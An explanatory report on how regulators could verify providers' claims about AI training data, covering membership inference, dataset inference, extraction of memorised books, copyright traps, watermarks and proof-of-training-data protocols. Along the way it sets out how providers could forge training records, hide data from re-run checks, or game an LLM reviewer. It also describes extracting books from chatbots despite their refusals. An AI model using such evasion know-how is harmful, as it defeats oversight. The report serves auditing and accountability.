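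The reviewers also rated how likely each system was to comply with the article in question. Of the 45 ratings for hiring systems, 15 were the highest possible, even though nobody had built these systems.

The reviewers had no real files to compare the excerpts with and judged them against their own idea of such a file, so this did not test whether experts can detect forgeries. An excerpt about one article is also easier to invent than a complete file with test logs that agree with each other. But a dishonest provider has an easier task than GPT-4.1 mini did, because it starts with a real product and a real file. The CV tool's maker would only have to change "38% from women" to "48%".

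The experts didn't always reach the same conclusion from the same text. Their agreement on compliance was 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Much of the disagreement came from two reviewers, one consistently strict and the other lenient. For one credit-scoring system, the three ratings were 1, 5 and 5.

An authority short of staff might use a language model to review the files first. In the same study, Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the median expert rating on 113 of the 120 excerpts, while o3-mini gave higher ratings than the median expert on 54% of them. Marino and colleagues warn that providers could game such a system. If the CV tool's maker knew which model the authority used, it could rewrite its file until that model rated it favorably, without changing the tool. Even a model that matched the experts perfectly could assess only what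 was in the file.

### Why an unverified statement is still worth having

A written statement commits the provider to one account before anyone knows which parts of it will matter. Suppose a publisher finds evidence in 2028 that the language model's provider trained on pirated novels. Without documents, the provider could reply that it never promised to use only licensed books. But if it has put claim 2 in its file for the AI Office, it has to defend that claim or admit the claim was wrong.

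The claim also gives other people something to compare with what they know. Food labels work this way too, even though official checks are weak. The juice company POM Wonderful was able to sue its competitor Coca-Cola over allegedly misleading claims about pomegranate juice, although a jury eventually found for Coca-Cola. The FDA could discover that 48% of products had the wrong vitamin figures only because the labels had figures on them.

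False statements are also easier to punish than unlawful training. To fine a provider for training on unlicensed books, someone would have to decide whether the training was legal, which can take courts years. If the provider tells the AI Office in reply to a formal request that it used no unlicensed books, the Office only has to show that the statement was incorrect and that the provider was at least negligent. That might deter an employee from signing a statement she knows is false, and it gives her a reason to check one she isn't sure about.

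These benefits depend on how specific the statement is. "Our crawler obeyed robots.txt on every site from March to June 2025" is risky to write if it's false, because a single website's server log could disprove it. Nobody can disprove that a company "may use" a filter, or that it collected "some data" before a certain date. A provider can fill a summary with statements like these without risking a fine for lying. But the Commission can already ask for corrections to such a summary, and it can notice that the domain list is missing without seeing any training data.

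## What can tests on a finished model reveal about its training data?

A novelist who doubts claim 2, that the provider used only licensed books, can't see the provider's data, contracts or invoices, but she can use the model. Researchers have developed four ways to infer from a model's behaviour which texts it was trained on. None of them relies on the provider's documents, so a positive result is evidence independent of the provider's own account.

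The tests someone can run depend on their access to the model. Most methods need token probabilities, which a language model calculates for every token that could come next. Some online services show customers these probabilities, but others may show only the model's answers. Anyone with the model's weights can calculate the probabilities for any text, so researchers mostly work on models with public weights. The AI Office can also ask for the weights of closed models.

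| Method | What it tests | Access | What else the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Whether one text was in the training data | Token probabilities | Ideally, a similar model trained without the text |
| Dataset inference | Whether a collection of texts was in the data | Token probabilities | Similar texts that the provider can't have used |
| Extraction | Whether the model can reproduce a text | Outputs, or token probabilities for a precise measurement | The text |
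| Planted markers | Whether marked text was in the data | Usually token probabilities | A marker added before the provider collected the text |

### Membership inference

Training makes each correct token a little more likely. A model should therefore predict a text from its training data slightly better than it would have done otherwise, and membership inference looks for this difference:

1. The tester runs a text through the model and records the probability of each token that actually comes next.
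2. She averages the logarithms of these probabilities into a score.
3. If the score is above a threshold, she concludes that the text was in the training data.

But some texts are easy to predict even if the model never trained on them. A newly written rental contract full of standard clauses can score well, while a strange poem can score badly even after training. Some tests correct for this by comparing the score with how much an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. Others score only the least likely tokens, which leaves out the standard phrases. The best correction is to compare the model with a reference model, a similar one trained without the text. If both predict the text equally well, it is probably just easy to predict.

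A test is judged by its true-positive rate, the share of training texts it catches, and its false-positive rate, the share of other texts it wrongly flags. A stricter threshold lowers both. Researchers often summarise the trade-off with the AUC, which is the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random other text. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect test. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), Carlini, Chien and colleagues argued that tests should instead be judged by their true-positive rate when the false-positive rate is very low, because a test can have a decent AUC without being able to confidently identify any training texts.

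By either measure, the early results on large language models were poor. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters. Developers had trained these models on the Pile, a public collection of text, and had held part of it back. The AUC stayed below 0.6 for every kind of text except computer code. One reason is that developers train on huge amounts of data and usually go through it only about once. Another is that held-back text can overlap with the training data. In the held-back Wikipedia articles, 32.5% of seven-word sequences also appeared in the training data.

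Earlier papers had reported much better results, but they had compared old articles with articles written after the model was trained. The tests were detecting the difference in dates. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) showed this by replacing the old articles with others from the same period that the developers had never used for training. One of the leading tests still distinguished them from the newer articles, with an AUC of 0.7.

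The tests may have been too weak. Carlini and colleagues had proposed a stronger one, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which trains many reference models on different samples of data and compares the target's score with theirs. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to try LiRA on language models with up to a billion parameters. It clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under normal training conditions and was 0.553 for the largest model. They mostly used 128 reference models per test. Training that many for the 70-billion-parameter model in the example file would occupy the provider's 4,096-chip cluster for almost 16 years.

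*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, October 2026) reports the cleanest experiment so far. It used OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published the training data and its order. The researchers matched documents into 7,814 pairs by source, length and difficulty, and chose one document from each pair at random. They then repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training with the chosen documents inserted. The institute's own version, trained on the same data in the same order without the insertions, served as a near-perfect reference model.

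Training did leave a trace. In 85.4% of the pairs where the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once, its predictability rose more than its partner's. But when the threshold was set to flag 1% of the other documents, the test caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones. Without a reference model, no test caught more than 1.6%.

A refined score detected 8.8%, and setting a separate threshold for each kind of document raised this to 31.4%. Much of that improvement came from short posts on question-and-answer websites. The figure was only 12.5% for scientific papers, which are closer in length to novels than the posts are.

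The test detected scientific papers much more often when they were repeated in the training data. It caught 6% after one copy, 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight, although the figures for repeated papers are based on only about a hundred pairs each. A bestseller with pirated copies all over the web is therefore much easier to detect than a first novel that sold 400 copies.

### What a hit on one book is worth

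Suppose the novelist has a test that catches 10% of training texts and wrongly flags 1% of others, and it flags her unlicensed book. How sure she should be that the provider used the book depends on how likely that was before the test, so a 1% false-positive rate doesn't by itself mean she can be 99% sure.

Take 10,000 unlicensed books, of which the provider used 100. The test catches 10 of those 100 and wrongly flags 99 of the other 9,900. Only 10 of its 109 hits are right, so a hit on a book means about a 9% chance that the provider used it. If the provider had used 5,000 of the books, there would be 500 correct hits and 50 wrong ones, and the chance would be about 91%. As a formula:

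probability after a hit = (prior × 10%) / (prior × 10% + (1 − prior) × 1%)

The prior is the probability before the test.

| Prior | After a hit | After a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 91% | 48% |

She cannot learn from the test which row she is in. A prior of 50% would have to come from other evidence, such as a former employee's account of how the provider got its books. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) also found that the share of LiRA's hits that were correct fell sharply from near-perfect once the priors were realistic and developers had taken standard measures against overfitting, where a model fits its training examples too closely. Those measures did not reduce the models' accuracy, so an honest provider with good engineers may weaken the test without meaning to.

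She could test a second passage. If the errors were independent, a second hit would raise the probability from 9% to about 50%. But if her book is easy to predict because it follows genre conventions, every chapter will score well for the same reason, and the second hit adds much less.

An inspector can instead test all 10,000 books and count the hits, because claim 2 is false if the provider used any unlicensed book, and she doesn't need to know which. If the provider is honest, she should get about 100 hits. If it used 1,000 of the books, she should get about 190. Chance alone would rarely move the count by more than 30 (again assuming independent errors), so 190 hits would be strong evidence against the claim, but only if the false-positive rate is really about 1%. If it is 2%, she would get about 200 hits from an honest provider.

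### Why the false-positive rate is hard to establish

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that nobody outside the company can know this rate for a commercial model. The relevant rate is how often the provider's model would have scored this well on this book if the provider had trained it without the book. To measure that, someone would have to train the model again without it, preferably many times. An outsider knows neither the data nor the exact method and couldn't afford it anyway. So testers estimate the rate from other texts instead, and Zhang and colleagues find a problem with each choice:

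- Books published after the provider collected its data are certainly not in it. But they mention newer events and may differ in subject and style, so the model may find them harder for reasons that have nothing to do with training.
- Texts from just before and just after the collection date are more alike. This only works for texts from those few weeks, and the provider may have copied that particular source a year earlier or added newer data later.
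- An author's unpublished drafts have the right author and subject, but they are usually less polished than the published book.

Another, subtler problem with drafts is that publishing a book changes the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". Even if a developer removed every excerpt of the novels from its training data, the published version would still be far more predictable to its model than one about Leo Osborne, because the model would have learned from fan pages, reviews and Wikipedia. For the same reason, a chatbot's ability to summarise a novel doesn't show that its developer trained it on the novel.

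*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes how a company accused of training on particular data could discredit the auditor in court. Membership tests often flag texts that closely resemble a training text but weren't in the training data, and the company could show the judge a few of these mistakes.

I would be wrong to read the argument as saying that the tests are useless.

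The argument rules out proof by an outsider, but an inspector may not need proof. An unusual number of hits could be reason enough to ask for more documentation. The argument also assumes that nobody can retrain the model. Banaei and colleagues found that a reference model trained on the same data in a different order worked almost as well as their near-perfect one, so someone with the full training record could do much better than the novelist. Still, Banaei and colleagues caught only 3.8% of the documents, even though they knew their false-positive rate exactly. Solving the problem that Zhang and colleagues describe would tell an inspector how often the test wrongly flags a document, but it would not help the test catch more of the documents used in training.

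### Pooling many texts

A publisher with 500 novels can ask whether the provider used its catalogue, which is a much easier question than whether it used one particular book. Dataset inference adds up faint signals that mean little on their own. In the version by Maini and colleagues, a trusted arbiter carries out the test, because it needs information about token probabilities that the public may not have. The AI Office could play this role. The procedure has four steps:

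1. The publisher supplies passages from its published books and comparable passages that it has never published. The arbiter splits each set in half.
2. Using the first halves, the arbiter runs many different membership tests and works out which combination best separates published from unpublished text.
3. It applies this combination to the second halves, so that every passage gets a score.
4. A statistical test shows whether the two groups of scores differ by more than chance would explain.

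Maini and colleagues needed about 1,000 passages. On models trained on the Pile, their method detected the training data in every part of the collection and raised no false alarm when they compared two sets of text not used in training. They counted any p-value below 0.1 as a detection. With that cut-off, up to one honest provider in ten would fail by chance, even with perfect comparison texts. A regulator would want a stricter cut-off, which would require more text.

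Banaei and colleagues needed far fewer documents under their ideal conditions. Thirteen matched pairs gave them an 80% chance of detecting the inserted documents, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. When they used an earlier public checkpoint of the model as the reference, they needed 87 pairs.

They also tested the method on 13 scientific papers that they had never inserted, comparing them with posts from question-and-answer websites. The test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. The model had been trained on other scientific papers during the experiment, which made it better at predicting scientific papers in general. A larger sample doesn't correct this kind of error and only makes the wrong result look more certain.

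The result therefore depends on the comparison texts, and few publishers have good ones. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) points out that authors rarely set text aside for a future audit, and that even slight differences between the comparison texts and the texts being tested can produce false positives. It proposes having a language model imitate the author's work and then correcting for the differences between human and machine text. It is unclear whether a court would accept such imitations as the standard of comparison. Sometimes nobody can produce more of the real text, because the author has died or because, as *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) notes, the source of a dataset may no longer be available.

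### Extracting memorised text

If a model writes out a page of a novel word for word, the tester has much less need of statistics. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how much of a book a model has memorised in this sense:

1. They took a passage of 100 tokens and split it in half.
2. They gave the model the first half and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the second half.
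3. If this probability was at least 0.1%, they counted the second half as memorised.
4. They moved ten characters along and repeated the procedure until the end of the book.

A threshold of 0.1% is strict because the model has to get 50 tokens in a row right. If each token had a probability of 80%, the whole sequence would have a probability of about 1 in 70,000. To reach 0.1%, the tokens need an average probability of about 87%, which almost never happens with ordinary prose that the model hasn't memorised.

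Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models with public weights on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated as an unauthorised download. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel and reproduced nearly the whole book when given only the first few words. But most models had memorised little or nothing of most books, and the same Llama model had memorised about 0.6% of random passages from Books3.

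Cooper and colleagues also tested models whose developers hadn't disclosed whether they used Books3, and concluded that models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google had learned from at least parts of some of the books. An inspector could use the same method to check claim 2 if she had the model's weights. Ideally, she would have the version from before the provider turned the model into a chatbot, because the method works best on models that simply continue a text.

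To check for false positives, the researchers tested books that couldn't have been in the models' training data. Llama reproduced only the copyright notice and popular quotations from a novel published in 2025, after its training. The probabilities for the rest of the book were at least twelve orders of magnitude below the threshold. Zhang and colleagues accept extraction as sound evidence because the chance that a model produces a long, unusual passage without having learned it is too small to need a precise estimate.

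The evidence shows that the words were in the training data, but how they got there can be unclear. Cooper and colleagues also tested Microsoft's Phi-4, which wasn't trained on whole copyrighted books, on a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates. They found four memorised passages, all famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama. Both appear widely on the web, so Phi-4 could have learned them without training on the book.

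Near-duplicates also make test results harder to interpret, because a model can complete a passage word for word without having trained on an exact copy. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, identified 50-token sequences that a model could complete word for word, deleted every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete about 40% of them. Some of these remained in the data as near-identical copies or shorter fragments, and others followed a simple pattern, such as counting. When they also deleted partial matches, the share fell to about 1%.

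So if a model reproduces a famous opening line, that is weak evidence against claim 2. Several pages of unremarkable prose from the middle of an obscure novel would be much stronger evidence, because hardly anyone quotes such pages. Even then, the provider might have unknowingly collected a pirated copy in a web crawl. Claim 2 would still be false, but the provider could argue that it hadn't been negligent.

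Liu and colleagues also found that they could teach a model to complete a text by training it on overlapping fragments, none of them long enough to count as a match. A provider that did this with novels could hand over its real dataset, and a search for long passages would find nothing. Testing the model could then reveal what that search had missed.

Output filters cause the opposite problem, because they can hide text that a model has memorised. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered between 4% and 96% of the first Harry Potter novel from four commercial chatbots, and the lowest figure came from one that refused to continue after the first chapter. A refusal shows how the product behaves and says little about the weights behind it. (A German court has already treated memorised text as a possible infringing copy.)

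### Markers planted in advance

Mapmakers used to add invented streets to their maps so they could tell when a competitor had copied them. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tried this with books in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*. They inserted nonsense passages into thousands of public-domain books before a partner team trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them, and then ran membership tests on the passages.

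The traps had to be very conspicuous to work. Short and medium-length passages left no detectable trace even after 100 repetitions in a book. Passages of 100 tokens repeated 1,000 times were detectable, with an AUC of 0.75. Those repetitions add 100,000 tokens to each book, roughly doubling the average book's length, and few novelists would agree to that. A newspaper can use traps more easily because it can spread the repetitions over thousands of web pages and hide them where crawlers pick them up but readers don't see them.

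Developers may remove such traps without looking for them, because they routinely delete repeated text. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests using slightly different versions of the same trap, which are harder to recognise as duplicates. It acknowledges that a developer determined to find the traps could still filter them out.

A random marker also solves the problem of the unknown false-positive rate. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a news publisher gives each article a random nine-digit number. Later, someone with access to the model's token probabilities ranks the real number against the alternatives. If the provider didn't train on the article, the real number has no advantage, so the chance of a false positive is easy to calculate:

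false-positive rate ≤ (rank that counts as a hit) / (number of possible markers)

There are a billion nine-digit numbers. If the publisher counts a hit only when its number ranks in the top 1,000, the risk of a false accusation is at most one in a million. The publisher knows this because it drew the number at random itself, just as Banaei and colleagues knew their odds from tossing the coins themselves. It should be able to prove when it drew the number, for example by leaving a sealed list with a notary. The formula limits false accusations but doesn't make the marker easy to detect. The results for copyright traps suggest that a number appearing once or twice would leave hardly any trace.

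Watermarks work in a similar way for text written by AI. A company secretly sorts its model's vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens and makes the model choose green ones slightly more often. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the list can count the green tokens. Zhang and colleagues describe a passage with 28 green tokens where a human writer would have used about 9. A count that high would happen by chance less than once in a trillion times. A model trained on enough of this text also produces green tokens more often.

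This is the most promising test for claim 4, and Shen and colleagues suggest that developers could use it to check their competitors. According to Zhang and colleagues, detection can work when as little as 5% of the training text carries the watermark. For the model in the example file, 5% would be 750 billion tokens, so the test might miss a provider that had trained on a few billion tokens from a rival's model. Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, so a rival's output could more realistically make up 5% of one. The AI Office would also need the rival's secret list, which the rival would probably share willingly.

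### Which claims the tests can refute

| Claim | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| 1. 15 trillion tokens | None, because the tests identify texts and can't count them |
| 2. Only licensed books | Long passages of ordinary prose from an unlicensed book |
| 3. No opted-out websites | A random marker from a page whose owner had opted out |
| 4. No output from rival models | A rival's watermark |
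| 5. Tuned on 40,000 applications | A clear signal from applications outside the 40,000 |
| 6. Stable when someone rewords a CV | None, because the claim isn't about training data |

To test claim 3, the website owner would have to add the marker after opting out. Detecting it in the model still wouldn't show whether the provider's own crawler collected the page.

Claim 5 may be easier to test than the claims about the language model. Duan and colleagues note that many of the earlier successes with membership inference came from models fine-tuned with more than ten passes over the same data. If the CV tool's provider trained its model that way, an employer that had refused to sell its applications might be able to show that the provider had used them anyway. The employer would need similar applications for comparison and more access than a customer gets, because a tool that answers only "invite"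 or "reject" doesn't reveal token probabilities. The test couldn't check the 48% share of women.

### Why a miss confirms nothing

Meta trained its Llama models on Books3, a dataset that includes Richard Kadrey's fantasy novel *Sandman Slim*. Cooper and colleagues could extract less than 0.4% of the novel from any model they tested. An inspector who didn't know about Books3 might have taken this as evidence that Meta had never used the book.

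A test can also miss a text because the tester didn't try hard enough. Cooper and colleagues extracted about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with prompts of 50 tokens, and nearly 80% with prompts of 800 tokens. Different tests also find different texts. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the texts that membership inference detected and those they could extract.

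Later training also weakens the evidence. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, documents inserted near the beginning of training kept at most 21% of their original effect by the end. The tests without a reference model did little better than chance on documents the researchers had inserted themselves.

A provider might still offer a clean extraction test to support claim 2. The AI Office should then ask how many of the licensed books the same test found, since the provider says those were in the data. Suppose it found passages from 10% of them and none from 1,000 unlicensed bestsellers. If the provider had used 30 of the bestsellers, the test would have had about a 96% chance of finding at least one, so the provider probably used fewer. But this calculation assumes that the provider treated both groups alike, and the provider may have repeated the licensed books in training, which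 would make them easier to find. The calculation also doesn't cover unlicensed books outside the 1,000 tested, which claim 2 includes.

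## Can an inspector check a training record by re-running parts of it?

An inspector who has the training record can repeat the training and see whether she gets the same model, instead of looking for traces in the finished model. The record consists of the training data in the order the provider used it, the code and settings, the checkpoints, and the random seeds, the numbers that fix every "random" choice the program makes. If she gets the same model, she has good evidence that this data produced it. She can then count the tokens to check claim 1 and search the text for unlicensed books to check claim 2.

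For the CV tool, the inspector could repeat the whole training run. One pass through the 40,000 applications takes about 12 chip-hours, so 32 chips could do ten passes in an afternoon. If the provider had used 52,000 applications instead, her weights would differ from the provider's. But she would need the untuned language model, which belongs to another company, and the applications, which the provider may have deleted.

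Retraining the language model would take 4.4 million chip-hours. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a government that routinely audited developers this way would have to spend as much on computing as all of them combined. So researchers have looked for ways to repeat only a sample of the training.

### Proof-of-Learning

Each training step depends only on the current state of the training program, mainly the weights, and on the next batch of data. An inspector can therefore start at any checkpoint, without repeating what came before. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned this into a procedure:

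1. The provider saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, which divides the training into segments.
2. It records which data it used in each segment and publishes hashes of them, so that it can't swap the data later.
3. The inspector chooses some segments.
4. For each one, she loads the checkpoint at the start, trains on the recorded data, and compares her weights with the checkpoint at the end.

Her weights will usually differ a little from the saved ones because chips round numbers differently, so she has to allow some error. Later versions measure it like this:

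error = distance between her weights and the saved ones / distance the weights moved during the segment

Jia and colleagues wanted to help a company prove that it had trained a model after someone else stole it. A thief would have the final weights but no checkpoints, and Jia and colleagues argued that inventing a convincing series of checkpoints would take at least as much work as training. To save effort, their verifier re-runs only the segments in which the weights changed most, since they expected forgeries to contain suspiciously large changes.

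*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that forging a record could take much less computation than training. Some of these researchers had designed the original procedure. An earlier attack exploited the permitted error by placing invented checkpoints so close together that every step between them was smaller than the tolerance. The verifier could stop that attack by choosing shorter segments, but Fang and colleagues found other attacks that worked across different settings. Because the verifier checks the largest updates, a forger can also include a few large, genuine ones and make up the rest.

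They found that adjusting the tolerance to the size of each update defeated every attack known at the time. But they couldn't prove that it would defeat future attacks, and they concluded that nobody could design a provably robust check without a better theory of how deep learning works.

The AI Office would face a harder opponent than a model thief, because the language model's provider has the genuine record and can alter it. The provider may also be willing to spend more on a forgery than the original training cost, if the alternative is admitting that it trained on a million pirated books.

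### Proof-of-training-data

Choi and colleagues designed a protocol for this opponent. Suppose a provider trained on a dataset D* and obtained the weights W*. A valid proof-of-training-data protocol must meet two conditions:

- If the provider reports D* honestly, the inspector accepts the record with probability at least 1 − δ₁.
- If the provider reports any other dataset D for the same weights, she rejects the record with probability at least 1 − δ₂, whatever forgery the provider can feasibly compute.

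Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be much smaller than one half. Choi and colleagues offer a set of tests that together make forgery difficult, but they don't claim to have a protocol that provably meets this definition.

One part of the protocol prevents the provider from finding a different dataset that would really lead to the same weights. Without such a rule, forgery is trivial, because the provider can declare that the finished weights were its random starting point. The protocol therefore makes the provider calculate its random seed from the data:

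seed = hash(hash of passage 1, hash of passage 2, …, a number the provider chooses)

The seed is calculated from the declared data and determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. If the provider later deletes one pirated novel from the declared data, the seed changes, and the checkpoints from the real training run no longer match the record. The provider can still calculate the seed from the licensed books alone and add pirated ones during training, so the inspector needs other tests to detect that.

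### The memorisation test

The protocol's cheapest test uses the fact that a model predicts a passage unusually well just after training on it. For each passage, the inspector calculates:

memorisation = average prediction error on held-out text − prediction error on the passage

The held-out text comes from the same dataset, but the provider never trained on it. If the record is genuine, the model's memorisation of a segment's passages should jump at the checkpoint that ends the segment and then fade. This jump is easier to detect than the traces used in membership inference on a finished model, because the inspector has the checkpoints from immediately before and after the segment.

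The inspector can check the order of the data by comparing the jump for each passage in a segment with the median jump for passages from the whole training run. If the provider made up the order, about half of the segment's passages should have jumps above the median. The chance of 65 or more out of 100 being above it would then be less than 0.2%.

A similar comparison gives an upper limit on how much of the declared data the provider skipped. The inspector finds the range that contains the smallest 10% of jumps for held-out text. Skipped passages behave like held-out text, so about 10% of them should also fall in that range. If 4% of all declared passages fall there, the provider skipped at most about 40% of the declared passages. A high limit doesn't prove fraud, because the true share may be zero, but it is a reason to re-run the segment.

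Choi and colleagues tried their tests on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments. They also found the memorisation effect in Pythia, a family of public models, where it was clearer in the version with a billion parameters than in the one with 70 million. These are the forgeries they simulated:

| What the provider does | What gives it away |
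|---|---|
| Splices two training runs together | The weights jump at the splice, and later checkpoints show no memory of the data before it |
| Invents checkpoints between two real ones | The invented checkpoints haven't memorised their segments' data |
| Skips some of the declared data | Too many declared passages look like held-out text |
| Trains on undeclared data as well | The weights move unusually far, and a re-run gives different weights |

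Splicing matters for claim 1 because a provider that trained on 30 trillion tokens could try to cut 15 trillion out of the record and join the ends. Re-running random segments would probably miss this, since only one segment is false. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends checking every segment for this kind of forgery with tests that need little compute.

The memorisation test can't detect undeclared data, because the inspector doesn't know which passages to test. In the experiment, Choi and colleagues added either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% of computer code to a single segment. Both additions made the weights move noticeably further than in neighbouring segments, and re-running the segment confirmed the difference. But a provider could add less data, or hide the movement by temporarily training with smaller updates than it reports. Choi and colleagues say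 their method can't yet detect copyright violations, which would be its most obvious use for claim 2.

The tests take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. The inspector samples 1% of the passages and makes the equivalent of four sets of predictions with them, each taking about a third as much compute as training on the same text (4 × 1% × 1/3 ≈ 1.3%). For the model in the example file, that would be about 59,000 chip-hours, or 14 hours on the provider's cluster, not counting re-runs.

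### How many segments to re-run

Suppose the provider saved a checkpoint about once an hour for 45 days, which gives roughly 1,000 segments of 15 billion tokens each. If the inspector picks segments at random, and a re-run always exposes a false one, her chance of finding at least one is approximately:

chance = 1 − (1 − share of false segments)^(number of checks)

| False segments | Chance of finding one in 60 checks |
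|---|---|
| 5% (50 of 1,000) | 95% |
| 1% (10 of 1,000) | 45% |
| 0.1% (1 of 1,000) | 6% |

The 60 checks use 6% as much compute as the original training, or about 264,000 chip-hours. That is a reasonable amount for catching a provider that falsified much of its record. But if only one segment is false, the inspector would have to re-run 950 of the 1,000 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

A provider that wanted to hide 3,000 pirated novels could add them all to one segment. At 100,000 tokens each, they would make the segment 2% longer. Choi and colleagues didn't test an addition that small, and it might not change the weights enough to arouse suspicion. An inspector who checked 60 segments at random would miss the altered one 94% of the time.

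More frequent checkpoints improve the inspector's chance of finding a false segment. If a provider trained on 15 billion undeclared tokens, they would fill one of the 1,000 segments, and an inspector who re-ran 60 segments would have a 6% chance of finding it. With ten times as many checkpoints, the same tokens would fill ten of 10,000 shorter segments. The inspector could re-run 600 of these with the same amount of compute, and her chance of finding at least one false segment would rise to 46%.

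The provider could also spread the 3,000 novels evenly, three to a segment. The record of every segment would then be false, so the inspector would be certain to re-run a false one. But three novels are only 0.002% of a segment's text, so their effect on the weights could easily be smaller than the error she has to allow for. Whether she catches this depends on how exactly she can repeat the calculation.

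### Why repeated training gives different weights

Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds it to 101. Different types of chip divide up large sums differently, so their totals can differ slightly, and these differences grow over many training steps.

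*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to remove these differences. The provider calculates with more digits than it needs and then rounds. When a result is so close to a rounding boundary that another chip might round it the other way, the provider records which way it rounded, and the auditor does the same. The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 of these corrections per training step. With them, three types of Nvidia chip produced identical weights for a 23-million-parameter image model and for a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 fine-tuned on Shakespeare.

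When training can be repeated exactly, an inspector doesn't have to allow for small differences that a forger could exploit. Even three extra novels in a segment's training data would almost certainly change the result. Exact repetition also makes disputes easier to settle. In the scheme Srivastava and colleagues propose, an auditor repeats the whole training run and compares hashes of the checkpoints with the provider's. If the final hashes differ, the two sides compare hashes at the halfway point, then halfway through the part where the disagreement must have begun, and so on. With 1,000 checkpoints, about ten comparisons identify the segment where the runs first diverged, and a judge needs to re-run only that segment.

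The method is a long way from working for a 70-billion-parameter model. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The provider also has to record far more rounding choices than the auditor needs. For GPT-2, the compressed log took up about 20 megabytes per 512-token step. At that rate, a log for 15 trillion tokens would fill almost 600 petabytes, and a larger model would need more per token. Srivastava and colleagues left training across many machines to future work, but the example model's cluster has 4,096 chips.

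An inspector could avoid part of the problem by using the same type of chip as the provider. Srivastava and colleagues got identical results when they repeated a run on the same type. But even a careful repetition with an unusually complete record can leave doubt about what caused a difference. Banaei and colleagues repeated the end of OLMo 2's training with extra documents, using the developer's settings and data files and checking the files' hashes. They still couldn't rule out that some of the differences they measured came from how they executed the run, such as how it added up the results of smaller batches.

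### Training in several stages

Few commercial models come from one uninterrupted run. Providers usually train a model on general text first, then on instructions and examples of good answers. Many also use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and the training program rewards the better ones.

The protocol can handle several datasets in a row, with a new seed for each. It doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the provider can't calculate a seed from text that the model hasn't generated yet. An inspector could still re-run recorded segments of reinforcement learning, but she would lose the protection against a provider that searches for a different dataset that produces the same weights.

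When one company builds on another's model, its training record has to link back to the other company's. Jia and colleagues require a proof for the starting weights too, and for any earlier model those weights came from. So the CV tool's provider would need a valid record from the language model's provider. Without it, the inspector could confirm the tuning on 40,000 applications but not how the model had been trained before that.

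Finally, an inspector has to check that the model being sold is the one in the training record. In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) propose using Proof-of-Learning to check that developers trained only on data from a public trust, but they note that a developer could pass the check, secretly continue training on other data, and sell the result. They suggest having the company that rents out the computers compare a hash of the deployed weights with a hash of the verified weights. This doesn't work if the developer owns the computers, but the AI Office could make the comparison itself on the developer's servers.

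### Keeping the data secret

A provider might accept all of this in principle and still refuse to hand over its data, code and checkpoints. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes doing the re-runs on a cluster that both sides trust:

1. The provider gives the inspector only hashes of its data, settings and checkpoints.
2. The inspector chooses the segments to check.
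3. The provider loads the real files onto the cluster, which has no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage.
4. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes, re-runs the segments, and reports only "passed" or "failed".

A neutral organisation could run the cluster, or the two sides could oversee it together. The cluster could also run agreed programs on the verified data, such as a search for a list of book titles. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that partial re-runs at a data centre both sides trust could verify practically every property of a training run, including its data.

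Shavit was writing about governments enforcing rules on companies or on each other, but the arrangement would suit the AI Office too. A provider could no longer object that officials might leak its data. But the AI Office would need a cluster of reasonable size. With 512 chips, the 60 checks would take about three weeks per model. Shavit also suggests building one cluster for each type of training chip, which would reduce rounding differences but increase the cost.

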